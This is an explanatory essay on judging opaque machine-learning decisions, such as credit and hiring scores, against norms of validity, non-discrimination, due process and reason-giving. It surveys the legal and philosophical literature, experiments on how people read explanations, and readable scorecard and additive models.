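# Can opaque machine learning decisions be evaluated against human normative standards?

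## What makes a machine learning decision hard to judge?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to score them so that an official or a manager can decide. Banks use it to approve loans, employers to choose whom to interview, and public agencies to allocate benefits. American lenders were already adding up points for things like occupation and length of residence in the 1970s, and since that decade US law has required lenders to give reasons to the people they turn down. People used to write the rules for such decisions by hand, or use simple statistics to produce rules that fit on a card. With machine learning, an algorithm derives the rules from records of past cases. The resulting rule may be too complicated for anyone to follow, or it may be easy to follow even though no one can explain the reason for it.

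Societies already have standards for decisions of this kind. A refusal should rest on relevant facts and should not discriminate, and the person should get a fair hearing and often an explanation. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have argued for more than a decade about whether those standards can still be applied when a model does the scoring. Part of the disagreement is about values, but much of it arises because people use the phrase "black box" for several different problems.

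### From past cases to a refusal

A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but nobody can observe that on the day of the decision. The lender instead has features, which are recorded facts, such as income or age, that correlated with repayment in past cases. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) formally describes how features lead to a decision, and its notation makes it easier to see where things can go wrong.

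A lender who knew whether each applicant would repay (y = 1) or not (y = 0) would lend to exactly those applicants with y = 1. Without that knowledge, the best alternative is to use the probability of repayment given the person's features x, p(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), and lend if it exceeds a threshold τ, otherwise refuse. The lender doesn't know p(x) either, so it has to estimate it by training a model, p̂. A training algorithm searches for the function whose scores on past cases come as close as possible to what actually happened. The applicant's file may also contain mistakes, so the recorded features x̃ may differ from x. The applicant gets the loan if p̂(x̃) > τ.

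A hypothetical lender records whether each applicant has a stable income (A) and whether she has a long credit history (B), each as a yes or no. Its threshold is 0.6.

| Stable income (A) | Long credit history (B) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.2 | refuse |
| yes | no | 0.5 | refuse |
| no | yes | 0.4 | refuse |
| yes | yes | 0.9 | approve |

The applicant has a stable income and a short credit history. She scores 0.5, and the lender refuses her.

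This example needs almost no training. There are only four kinds of applicant, so the lender could score each kind by the share of past borrowers of that kind who repaid. With twenty yes/no features there are 2²⁰ kinds, a little over a million, and no lender has past borrowers of every kind. The algorithm has to score the missing kinds by generalising from the others. How it does so depends on choices that developers made beforehand, such as which family of functions to search and how heavily to penalise complicated ones.

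The lender's decision to refuse her could be a mistake for different reasons. Perhaps she has a ten-year credit history abroad that never reached the lender's files, in which case her score should have been 0.9. Perhaps the file is right but the model is wrong, and people like her repay 65% of the time, not 50%. Even if the file and the model are both perfect, the lender refuses everyone who looks the same to the model as she does, and half of them would have repaid. Only additional features that distinguish between these people could remove that error, because better training can't.

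Somebody also has to choose the threshold. If a repaid loan earns the lender G and a default costs it L, then lending to a person with repayment probability p is profitable on average when pG > (1 − p)L, that is, when p > L/(G + L). A threshold of 0.6 suits a lender that loses one and a half times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan. Real defaults tend to cost far more than that, and real thresholds are higher. This calculation leaves out the applicant's own loss. If the lender also counted the harm W of refusing someone who would have repaid, the threshold would be L/(G + W + L). Once W exceeds half of G, the threshold drops below 0.5 and she gets the loan, although the model and her file haven't changed. Freiesleben and colleagues call the chance of error that a decision-maker accepts in this way "inductive risk", and they consider setting its level an ethical decision. This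 decision is easy to overlook because the threshold looks like another technical parameter.

### What people may ask of a refusal

Suppose the file is accurate and the arithmetic correct. Whether the refusal is acceptable still depends on the norm someone brings to it.

The plainest norm is validity, which requires that the features bear on repayment and that the scores match what borrowers go on to do. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) lists reliability and conformity with the rules of the community among the things a justification of an opaque model has to establish. Developers usually test reliability by holding some past cases back from training and using the model's errors on them to estimate its future errors. For the invented lender, about half of the held-back borrowers with a stable income and a short history should have repaid. The applicant lacks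 the loan records and probably the statistical knowledge to run this check, so the developer and the lender have to do it. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the scores will stay accurate, and a lender observes repayment only among the people it lends to. Once it refuses everyone in her row, it stops collecting the evidence that could show the 0.5 is out of date.

Non-discrimination is a separate requirement, and a valid score can violate it. American law forbids lenders to treat people worse because of race or sex. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, it also restricts neutral rules that disproportionately burden a protected group without good reason. The lender's table has no column for national origin, but the rule will still disadvantage recent immigrants, however well it predicts, because they tend to have short credit histories in their new country. In *Algorithmic Opacity as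 a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) describe a real case in which Amazon developed a model to screen CVs, hoping for more neutral hiring, but the model systematically disadvantaged women. How to measure such harm, and whether outcomes alone can reveal it, are also disputed.

Due process requires a procedure in which a person learns of a decision about her, can answer the case against her, and can get a mistake corrected. It applies mainly to governments, though credit and data-protection statutes impose parts of it on private firms, such as letting people see their files and dispute what is in them.

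People may also have a claim to reasons for a decision. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them intelligibly and treat them with respect. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) builds on this research and on the philosopher Seth Lazar's argument that whoever designs or runs an automated system with power over people owes them enough reasons for a reasonable person to determine whether that power is legitimate. Lazar's argument seems the stronger basis for requiring reasons, because Tyler's findings concern what people accept, and a soothing letter might reconcile someone to a decision that was plainly wrong. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas grant that explanation has value in itself, as a matter of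 dignity, but find that this value is hard to weigh against accuracy or fairness when they conflict, and that it doesn't help determine what kind of explanation to give.

### Describing a decision and justifying it

Suppose the lender shows the applicant the four scores, the threshold and her own row. She now has a complete explanation, in the sense of a description of how the model works and what produced the result. She can confirm that the lender followed its own rule, but not that the rule is a good one. She still doesn't know why a short credit history should take 0.4 points from a person with a steady income, or why the threshold should be 0.6. A justification would have to answer those questions by connecting the rule to a norm.

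In ordinary speech, people conflate the causes of a decision with the reasons that justify it. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2025) points out in *Deep opacity in AI* that someone who asks "why?" about a rejected credit card application is looking for both. Specialists conflate them too. A Harvard working group, quoted by Selbst and Barocas, took an explanation of a decision to mean "the reasons or justifications for that particular outcome". But the methods it proposed only describe how a decision was made, by listing the main factors, finding the smallest change that would flip the result, and comparing similar cases with different outcomes. Selbst and Barocas make the same complaint about the field and the law generally, arguing that the techniques and statutes they survey can help show how a model reaches its decisions but don't address why its rules are as they are.

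A full description of how a decision was produced may not justify it, but people sometimes have a justification without any description of the mechanism. For example, a judge's written opinion doesn't record what went on in the judge's brain, and people still accept it as a justification. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll notes in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that with human decision-makers, it can be enough to give a justification unrelated to the mechanism that produced the result.

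### Four sources of difficulty

In 2016 Jenna Burrell sorted complaints about opaque algorithms into three kinds. Companies and governments keep their methods secret, most people cannot read code, and learning algorithms, working at scale, produce results that don't match the way humans reason. Selbst and Barocas adapt and extend this taxonomy to four sources of difficulty: secrecy, the need for specialised knowledge, inscrutability and nonintuitiveness.

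Secrecy can mean that people don't know a scoring system exists. Businesses sell many consumer scores to each other, and the people scored never hear of them. It can also mean that people know about the system but can't find out how it works, because the firm claims a trade secret or fears that applicants will game the rules. Neither kind of secrecy requires a computer. A loan officer with a private list of bad streets is as secretive as any software company. The need for specialised knowledge isn't unique to computers either. An actuarial table is as unreadable without training as source code, yet few people think it poses a new problem for moral judgment.

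Selbst and Barocas argue that the remaining two properties, inscrutability and nonintuitiveness, set machine learning apart. This is best read as a claim about degree. They acknowledge that people complained about impenetrable rules long before computers, and that people want other kinds of decisions to make intuitive sense too. But they argue that machine learning is useful because it finds subtle patterns that people overlook, so its rules will tend to be more complex and less intuitive than a committee's.

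*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* separates "complexity opacity" from "proprietary opacity" but observes that both affect an applicant similarly, since either way she cannot see the decision as grounded in acceptable reasons. That seems right about her experience, but the remedies differ. A court can address proprietary opacity by ordering a firm to disclose its model, but a model with a million interacting parts would still be too long to read.

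### Rules too complicated to follow

Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that they defy practical inspection. Their test is what the computer scientist Zachary Lipton called simulatability, which is whether a person can work out in her head what the model will do with a given input. She may be able to do this for every input or only for part of the model, such as how the score changes with income. The test is undemanding, since she could predict what the model will do with no idea why it behaves as it does. The lender's table passes easily. Four mathematical properties tend to make larger models too hard to simulate.

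In a linear model, the output changes at a steady rate as an input changes, so a person who has seen a little of the model's behavior can extrapolate to the rest. The lender's model is not linear. From a baseline of 0.2, a stable income alone adds 0.3 and a long credit history alone adds 0.2, so a strictly additive rule would give 0.7 to someone with both. The model gives 0.9. The effect of a long credit history therefore depends on income, adding 0.2 for a person without a stable income and 0.4 for a person with one. Two features allow only one such interaction, but twenty allow 190 between pairs, in addition to those among three or more features.

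Monotonicity means that raising an input always moves the output in the same direction. The lender's model has this property because gaining A or B never lowers a score. If applicants with both had scored 0.3, the refused applicant would hurt her chances by building up a credit history, and general advice that "more is better" would be unsafe.

Continuity means that small changes in an input produce small changes in the output. Where it fails, the output of a model that has behaved smoothly may suddenly jump. Thresholds also create jumps in the decision, even when the underlying score is smooth. If the threshold is 0.6, for example, scores of 0.59 and 0.61 lead to opposite decisions.

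Dimensionality is the number of features. People can read a graph of two variables and picture three. With more than three, they have to hold the interactions in mind and soon lose track.

A real scorecard shows how little it takes. Winnie Taylor, a legal scholar writing in 1980, described a lender's point system that Selbst and Barocas revive as an example. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months received 39 points. Those who had been there between six months and a year and five months received 30, and from a year and a half to three years and five months the award fell to 27. Nobody got back to 39 until they had stayed seven and a half years. An applicant who waited until the week after her six-month mark threw away nine points. This is one feature, and already it is nonlinear, non-monotonic and discontinuous; the full system had many. A lender trying to explain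 it would either leave things out or bury the applicant in detail. (By 2018 credit models seemed to be tamer than this, and Selbst and Barocas suspect that the legal duty to give reasons had kept them so.)

The scorecard also complicates the story about machine learning, because it comes from an older generation of scoring. Still, the people who made it could print it and try to make sense of it. Müller stresses that with the neural networks behind much current machine learning, even the people who built the system can't say how it arrives at its outputs. He calls this "standard" opacity, as opposed to the "shallow" kind, in which a bank could find out the reasons but doesn't pass them on. Some networks also construct features that correspond to no human concept. This is common with images but matters less in lending, where experts usually pick the features by hand and each has a plain meaning.

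### Simple rules that make no sense

Suppose the invented lender keeps the same four scores and threshold, but B now stands for "filled in the application before noon" instead of a long credit history. Suppose also that the pattern is real and holds up on every batch of held-back loans. The table is as short as before, so the applicant can still simulate it in a second and see that the lender refused her because she applied in the afternoon.

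This rule is nonintuitive rather than inscrutable. Anyone can state it, but no one can connect it to a sensible account of why it holds. Selbst and Barocas distinguish nonintuitive results from counterintuitive ones, which are the opposite of what people expect, and unintuitive ones, which surprise people until someone explains them. People have no intuitions to apply to a nonintuitive rule. Selbst and Barocas quote the law professor Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers who know which shoes to advertise to a person from the fruit she eats at breakfast. Full disclosure does not help with such a rule, because people still have no reason to believe that the fruit has anything to do with the shoes. Taylor's scorecard is somewhat nonintuitive too. Each line is clear, but people can only guess why a newcomer should be a better risk than a resident of two years.

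Addressing inscrutability requires a usable description of the model's rules, while addressing nonintuitiveness requires an explanation of why the rules are what they are. The description has to come first, because nobody can judge whether a model is sensible without knowing roughly what it does. Even with a description, human intuition may not be good at judging the rules.

A popular proposal is to allow only causal relationships and ban "mere correlation", which would presumably rule out the morning-application rule. Selbst and Barocas think this misunderstands what people object to. People object to correlations that don't fit a familiar causal story, and rarely to those that do, even when the story is false. True causes can also be as baffling as any correlation. Mood, sleep and food may all play some part in what a person does, so a faithful causal model of missed loan payments could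 be very complicated. On their account, a causal model would predict more reliably, because it would be deterministic, but it would be no easier to check against human intuitions and values. The claim about determinism is too strong, since a causal model can include chance, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it.

A rule that tracks causes still resists some kinds of manipulation, which makes it more valid. Kroll imagines a credit model that picks up on the quality of applicants' clothes. Well-dressed applicants tend to have higher incomes and so are more likely to repay, but applicants who learned of the rule could borrow a suit and raise their scores without becoming any more likely to repay. Tracking causes doesn't help a model meet the other norms, though. If employers discriminate against a group, its members earn less and default more often as a result. A model that follows this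 chain is causal and easy to understand, but it is open to the same objection as before.

### Whether any system is wholly inscrutable

Kroll rejects the premise of much of this debate, that computer systems can be inscrutable. He considers this a category error because it treats the machinery as the thing to understand and ignores the people who built and deployed it. Those people judged the system adequate to some purpose and had grounds for that judgment, good or bad. Outsiders can examine those grounds even when nobody can trace the computation. A system can be understood through its design (its goals, its requirements and the alternatives its makers rejected) and through its results, by measuring its inputs, its outputs and what happens to people afterwards. Where all this information is missing, somebody chose to leave it out or withhold it. Kroll calls it malpractice when a firm trains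 a model on whatever data it has, without asking what the result should capture, and then uses it on people.

Cofone and Strandburg, both law professors, have recently backed this position with an argument about incentives. Decision-makers act to some degree on the public's behalf, but they also have their own interests, including avoiding scrutiny. They choose the algorithm, so they control how opaque it is. Readable models sometimes predict less well, but the loss may often be small. A firm can also disclose a model's objectives and training data even if nobody can read the model. Cofone and Strandburg therefore advise against taking a lender's claim that the technology is too complex at face value, since the lender benefits from that claim.

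Kroll's argument is convincing as an answer to excuses, but it less clearly answers Selbst and Barocas. A lender that chooses an unreadable model is responsible for it, but the model is still unreadable. Kroll favors a comparison with aviation, where very complex systems still come with firm guarantees of safety. But aircraft engineers can write down in advance what must always hold, for example that the control surfaces respond in a set way when the pilot moves a control. Nobody has an agreed specification of that kind for a fair refusal, and Kroll himself describes turning human values into engineering requirements as an open problem. His approach is also designed more for regulators and reviewers than for the person refused. He doubts that a right to individual explanations would do much good, so the applicant would have to trust that someone competent had examined the whole system.

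The disagreement is sharpest over the morning-application rule. If asked why it uses such a feature, the lender can truthfully reply that the model predicted best on loans held back for testing. Unless someone found a mechanism behind the rule, Kroll would presumably reject it along with the one about clothes. Selbst and Barocas consider that too quick, because they think machine learning is most valuable when it finds true patterns that no one would have imagined, and a policy of discarding whatever looks strange would discard those first.

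## Can people recognise an unjustified rule when they see it?

Showing people a model's rules helps them judge the model only if they can tell a good rule from a bad one. Many proposals for more readable models rest on the assumption that they can. The law professor Pauline Kim, for example, wrote that once a model is interpretable, people can at least discuss whether its grounds are acceptable. But describing a rule doesn't justify it, so people have to add their own beliefs about why a feature might matter and what a decision-maker may hold against someone. Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually get these beliefs from intuition and seldom notice this. By intuition they mean both common sense and an expert's trained judgment. They work through four examples, and intuition works well in only two of them.

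### Asthma and snow

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model consisted of rules that people could read, including one that assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The rule matched a pattern in the records, but anyone who knows a little about asthma will find it absurd. Asthmatic patients monitored their breathing and so went to hospital sooner, where doctors considered them high-risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. They died less often because of this extra care. A hospital that used the model's predictions to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatic patients home.

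The most accurate model was a neural network, which nobody could read. In a later talk, the computer scientist Rich Caruana (2017) reasoned that the network had probably learned the same asthma pattern. The researchers judged the network too risky for real patients and chose a simpler, slightly less accurate method. Removing the asthma problem from the network wouldn't have been enough, because it might have contained other bad patterns that the readable rules had missed. A later readable model also rated patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease as lower-risk.

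Even someone who knows where the asthma rule came from can't say whether it is acceptable without knowing what the model will be used for. Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare with the care they will receive, while a doctor deciding on that care needs to know how they would fare without it.

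The other easy example is a model that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues examined it with LIME, their method for estimating which parts of an input a model relied on, and found that the model relied mainly on whether there was snow in the background rather than on the animals.

Selbst and Barocas give three reasons why this mistake is so easy to see. People know what snow is, they know that it is not part of a wolf, and they can tell a story about how the error arose, since wolves tend to live in snowy places. The story is the weakest reason. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas both remembered the result but disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and they had to look it up. Either version would have sounded right. We can still be confident that the model made a mistake because everyone already knows that snow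 doesn't determine whether an animal is a wolf.

### Musical taste and web browsers

Selbst and Barocas point out that if the pneumonia model had linked skin cancer, instead of asthma, to a lower risk of death, even a specialist would have had no explanation for it. The link could have been an accident of the data or a discovery.

Hiring models can produce rules of this kind. *Incomprehensible Discrimination* (Grimmelmann and Westreich, 2016) presents a mock court ruling about a police department in a city of animals. The department's hiring model predicts job performance reasonably well and doesn't consider species, but it systematically prefers carnivores to herbivores, and nobody has explained why. In another of the paper's examples, the model relies on applicants' musical taste. Taste correlates with both job performance and membership of a protected group, and the groups differ in average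 performance. Taste may reflect something relevant to the work, or it may be a proxy for group membership.

Reading a rule isn't enough to tell whether it is justified. In an invented example, an employer has hired 100 people from group X and 100 from group Y, and has recorded who did well.

| | Likes jazz | Doesn't like jazz |
|---|---|---|
| Group X | 56 of 80 did well | 14 of 20 did well |
| Group Y | 10 of 20 did well | 40 of 80 did well |
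| Both groups | 66 of 100 did well | 54 of 100 did well |

Jazz fans do better overall, so a model given only musical taste will prefer them. But within group X, 70% do well whether or not they like jazz, and within group Y, 50% do. Taste helps predict performance only because it indicates which group someone is likely to be in. If fans had also done better within each group, taste would have added information beyond group membership. The rule would be "prefer jazz fans" in both cases, so someone who saw only the rule would need the figures for each group to tell which case applied.

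Grimmelmann and Westreich propose that if nobody can explain how musical taste relates to the job, a court should presume that the model has learned group membership unless the employer shows otherwise. Rejected applicants "deserve a better explanation than, 'The computer said so'", according to the ruling, as quoted on the legal review site Jotwell. Selbst and Barocas object that some unknown characteristic might influence both people's taste in music and their work. The rule would then be strange but legitimate, and the lack of an explanation may only mean that nobody has thought of the right one.

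Kim's example comes from a real study, which found that employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. Kim supposed that this was either explained by some unobserved variable or pure coincidence, and thought that a convincing story would make the difference. The chief analytics officer of the company involved already had a story. He told an interviewer that installing Firefox shows that you are an informed consumer who has made an active choice. That is plausible, but it is also plausible that a person who won't put up with the default browser won't put up with a dull job either. He could have given that explanation if the data had shown such people leaving early.

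Doctors knew that asthma was dangerous before they saw any model, so they could check the rule against that knowledge. Nobody has comparable knowledge about browsers and job tenure, so people can judge a rule linking them only by whether they can think of a plausible story for it. Such stories are easy to invent, as Selbst and Barocas found in the husky example.

### Whether to keep strange rules

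Anyone who relies on intuition therefore needs a policy for rules they have no intuition about. Selbst and Barocas think computer scientists and lawyers differ here. Computer scientists, as in the asthma and snow examples, look for obviously wrong relationships and overrule them, but may leave strange ones in the model. On the legal side, Kim, like Grimmelmann and Westreich, would reject relationships that make no sense, at least when the model disadvantages a protected group, unless the employer can defend them.

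Keeping strange rules preserves errors that don't alarm anyone, along with real discoveries. If the skin cancer patients had survived more often because they, too, were already under close medical supervision, the rule would be as dangerous as the one about asthma, and it would stay in the model. Testing on held-back cases wouldn't catch it, because those patients would have had the same supervision. The mistake would harm the people the model scores, who are badly placed to discover it.

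Discarding strange rules avoids that harm but reduces accuracy, because it also discards the unexpected true patterns that Selbst and Barocas value. It would also hurt some applicants, such as a person with a short credit history whom an odd but reliable feature would have shown to be a good risk. Nor does the policy remove false rules that make sense. People readily accept findings that agree with what they already believe, so they will easily find an explanation for a hiring rule that matches a common prejudice.

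American bank supervisors lean toward the stricter policy. The Federal Reserve Board has recommended that each feature in a credit model have a "nexus" with creditworthiness, to reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. Selbst and Barocas reply that a model as a whole can have a clear relationship to the outcome even if none of its features does.

When a strange rule burdens a protected group, the stricter policy seems right to me in one respect that doesn't depend on intuition. The employer has the records needed for a comparison like the one in the table, and the rejected applicant doesn't.

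The loss of accuracy is harder to defend elsewhere. Selbst and Barocas would rather rely on records of how developers built the model than on either policy.

### Experiments on people who read explanations

People should at least be able to recognise obviously unjustified rules by intuition. Researchers have tested whether they can, though some of the best-known experiments measured only whether people felt a decision was fair.

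Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, gave people in the UK fictional cases of a computer deciding against someone, for instance by refusing a loan or a cheap insurance premium. They explained the decisions in four styles: how much each factor had counted, what change would have altered the result, a similar past case, or statistics about people in the same demographic groups. In an online study, 325 people each saw one style or no explanation, and the style made little difference to how fair they rated the decisions. Another 65 people, who saw all four styles applied to the same person, rated them differently and tended to rate the similar past case lowest. Some of the 19 people in a lab study objected to statistical prediction as such, including the person quoted in the paper's title. The cases had no right answer, so these results don't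 show whether anyone judged well.

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) used a model that predicted whether defendants in Florida would reoffend, one version of which was known to give weight to race. They recruited 160 American crowd workers, who each rated the fairness of six predictions. In two of the six, changing the defendant's race could be enough to change the prediction, and people rated those two as less fair on average. The most effective explanation said that the defendant would have received a different prediction had he been "Caucasian", but it lowered ratings only among people who already thought it unfair to use race. A third of the participants considered using race fair or were neutral about it, and they rated the biased version no lower than a corrected one. As one would expect from Selbst and Barocas's argument, everyone could read the same fact about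 the model, but their verdicts depended on whether they already thought it unfair to use race.

Race is an easy feature to recognise. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) also tested a less obvious one. Their 350 participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. For some participants the model used gender itself, and for others it used the applicant's college, which could indicate gender because some were women's colleges. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. The chart helped people notice the unfairness when it listed gender, but not when it listed college. In both cases, people who saw the chart approved fewer women than those who didn't. Their predictions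 also became more accurate, because the researchers had built the link between gender and repayment into the data.

Goyal and colleagues suspect that the charts helped people rationalise the model's predictions. The charts did not show that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, or which colleges were associated with women. After participants with charts learned both facts, they recognised the proxy bias more often and approved more women.

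In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model whose one rule almost anyone would condemn on reading it. The model predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time. The 83 participants saw the model's predictions for eight candidates but not its rule. Some also saw accurate but unhelpful material, such as the accuracy figure, charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates. Those who saw all of this material agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and accepted more of its errors. Of the 28 people with the least information, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in the groups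 that saw more, and nobody in any group worked out the rule. The experiment doesn't show that a candid explanation would have failed, since the researchers chose the material to distract. But a company could choose its material in the same way without saying anything false.

Honest explanations can mislead too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that when an explanation states what would have won someone a loan, its natural reading may be false for a complex model. In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), a study of human resources managers using a recruitment system, the benefit of explanations depended on how much the managers knew about AI, and they may have overestimated their knowledge.

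One recent experiment seems more encouraging. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans to decide whether to grant parole. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, but the gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and on white candidates averaged 27 percentage points without AI, 17 with a recommendation and 11 with both.

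However, those averages are based on 8 decisions per person without AI, 16 with a recommendation and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. A participant who is right 60% of the time regardless of race will show an average gap of about 27 points over four Black and four white candidates, 19 points over eight of each, and 14 over sixteen of each. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers weren't a problem, but chance alone would produce nearly the pattern they found, so the result is weak evidence that the charts made anyone fairer.

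The evidence that explanations make people more accepting is stronger. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes research in which people were more likely to consider a decision fair if they got clear, individual reasons, whether a human or a machine had made it. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin have since found a similar effect for court rulings. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. According to the ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (November 2026), explanations raised confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned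 how it had reached its recommendation. Respect accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

A court has reason to welcome fewer appeals against correct rulings, but courts also find their mistakes through appeals. The reported results cover trust and the wish to appeal, not whether the ruling was right, so they can't show that explanations discouraged only hopeless appeals. The participants also only imagined losing. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the British justice system, identified no study of how an AI-assisted process had affected a real person whose case went through it.

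## What do explanation methods say about a decision?

The charts and statements that people read in these experiments describe a model. Developers can produce such a description in two ways. They can restrict the model to a form that people can read, or they can train whatever model predicts best and then use a second program to explain it. The second program feeds inputs to the trained model, records the outputs and reports a pattern, which is called a post hoc explanation.

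### Models built to be readable

Scorecards are the oldest readable models in lending. Statistical credit scoring dates from 1941, and by the 1990s most lenders had settled on scorecards based on logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), nothing has displaced them in regulated consumer lending. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) gives the general form as a sum:

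F(x) = β₀ + s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + s_K(x_K)

Here β₀ is a starting number, and each s awards points for a single feature, with the award changing only at fixed cut-offs.

The invented lender could replace its table with a scorecard. An applicant would start with 15 points, get 40 more for a stable income and 30 more for a long credit history, and need more than 60 for approval. The four kinds of applicant would then have 15, 55, 45 and 85 points, while the table, in hundredths, gives them 20, 50, 40 and 90. All four decisions stay the same, but every score is off by 5 because the scorecard adds the same points for a long history whether or not the applicant has a stable income, while the table adds more for those who do.

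An algorithm can choose the points in a scorecard. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) describes a scorecard that estimates whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It gives one point each for at least two earlier arrests, at least five earlier arrests, an arrest under a local ordinance, and being 18 to 24 on release. It subtracts one point from anyone aged 40 or over. Someone with s points has an estimated risk of 1/(1 + e^(1−s)), so a 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has 2 points and an estimated risk of 73.1%.

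Small decision trees replace the sum with questions. The lender's tree would first ask whether the applicant has a long credit history and refuse her if not, then ask about income. A rule list is a tree in which each question either settles the case or passes it on. Rudin's best-known example has three rules and predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. CORELS, the algorithm that found this list, looks for the list f that minimises

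(share of past cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f)

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce error by at least one percentage point to be included. There are too many possible lists to try them all, but CORELS can prove that large groups of them don't contain the best one. It solved this problem in under a minute.

Additive models are more flexible because they replace the fixed points for each feature with a curve. The reader gets one graph per feature and adds up the heights. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) treats scorecards as a special case of linear models, and linear models as a special case of additive ones. Developers can also add terms for pairs of features, which *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) says substantially improve accuracy with little loss of readability. With one such term, an additive model can reproduce the lender's table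 exactly. The formula is 0.2 + 0.3A + 0.2B + 0.2AB, where A and B are 1 for yes and 0 for no.

A developer can also impose a monotonic constraint on a chosen feature. This would have prevented the old scorecard from taking points away from applicants for staying longer at their address. A large model that obeys the constraint can still be unreadable in every other respect.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

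Rudin argues that, contrary to what many developers assume, a readable model need not predict less well than an opaque one, at least when the features already mean something to people, as income and earlier arrests do. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the records, and its most accurate models were simple.

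Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It takes more than 130 inputs, yet on data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as the three-rule list. More inputs also create more chances for error. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, the chance of at least one error in a 130-item form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Judges also have to combine the score with whatever the tool leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS omits this, whereas anyone can see what the three rules leave out.

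Rudin argues that post hoc explanations don't solve these problems because no explanation can match the model everywhere. If one did, the developer could use it instead of the model. Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should ban a black box whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require firms to publish how well readable methods do on the same task, so that outsiders could see how much accuracy, if any, the black box adds.

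COMPAS is an awkward example for showing that readable models predict as well as the best unreadable ones. As Rudin acknowledges, experts designed it without machine learning, and people could probably read it if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows only that a long secret questionnaire was unnecessary. The three rules also need a justification, since the first one predicts an arrest for every man between 18 and 20, including those with no record.

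### What readability costs in accuracy

Developers often measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 carefully chosen datasets, including several about credit. One of the 16 was the explainable boosting machine, a widely used additive model.

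| Task | Linear model | Additive model | Best of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit (Give Me Some Credit) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Home equity credit | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Credit card default | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.788 |
| Whether data scientists will change jobs | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.805 |
| Whether drivers will accept a coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |

On the three credit tasks, the additive model came within half a point of the best result. A plain linear model lost between 1.5 and 4.3 points, which roughly fits an older benchmark of 41 methods, where combining many models gained 3 to 5 points. Much of the accuracy loss that people attribute to readability therefore comes from using straight lines. On the coupon task, however, the additive model lost 4.5 points, presumably because the answer depends on combinations of several features.

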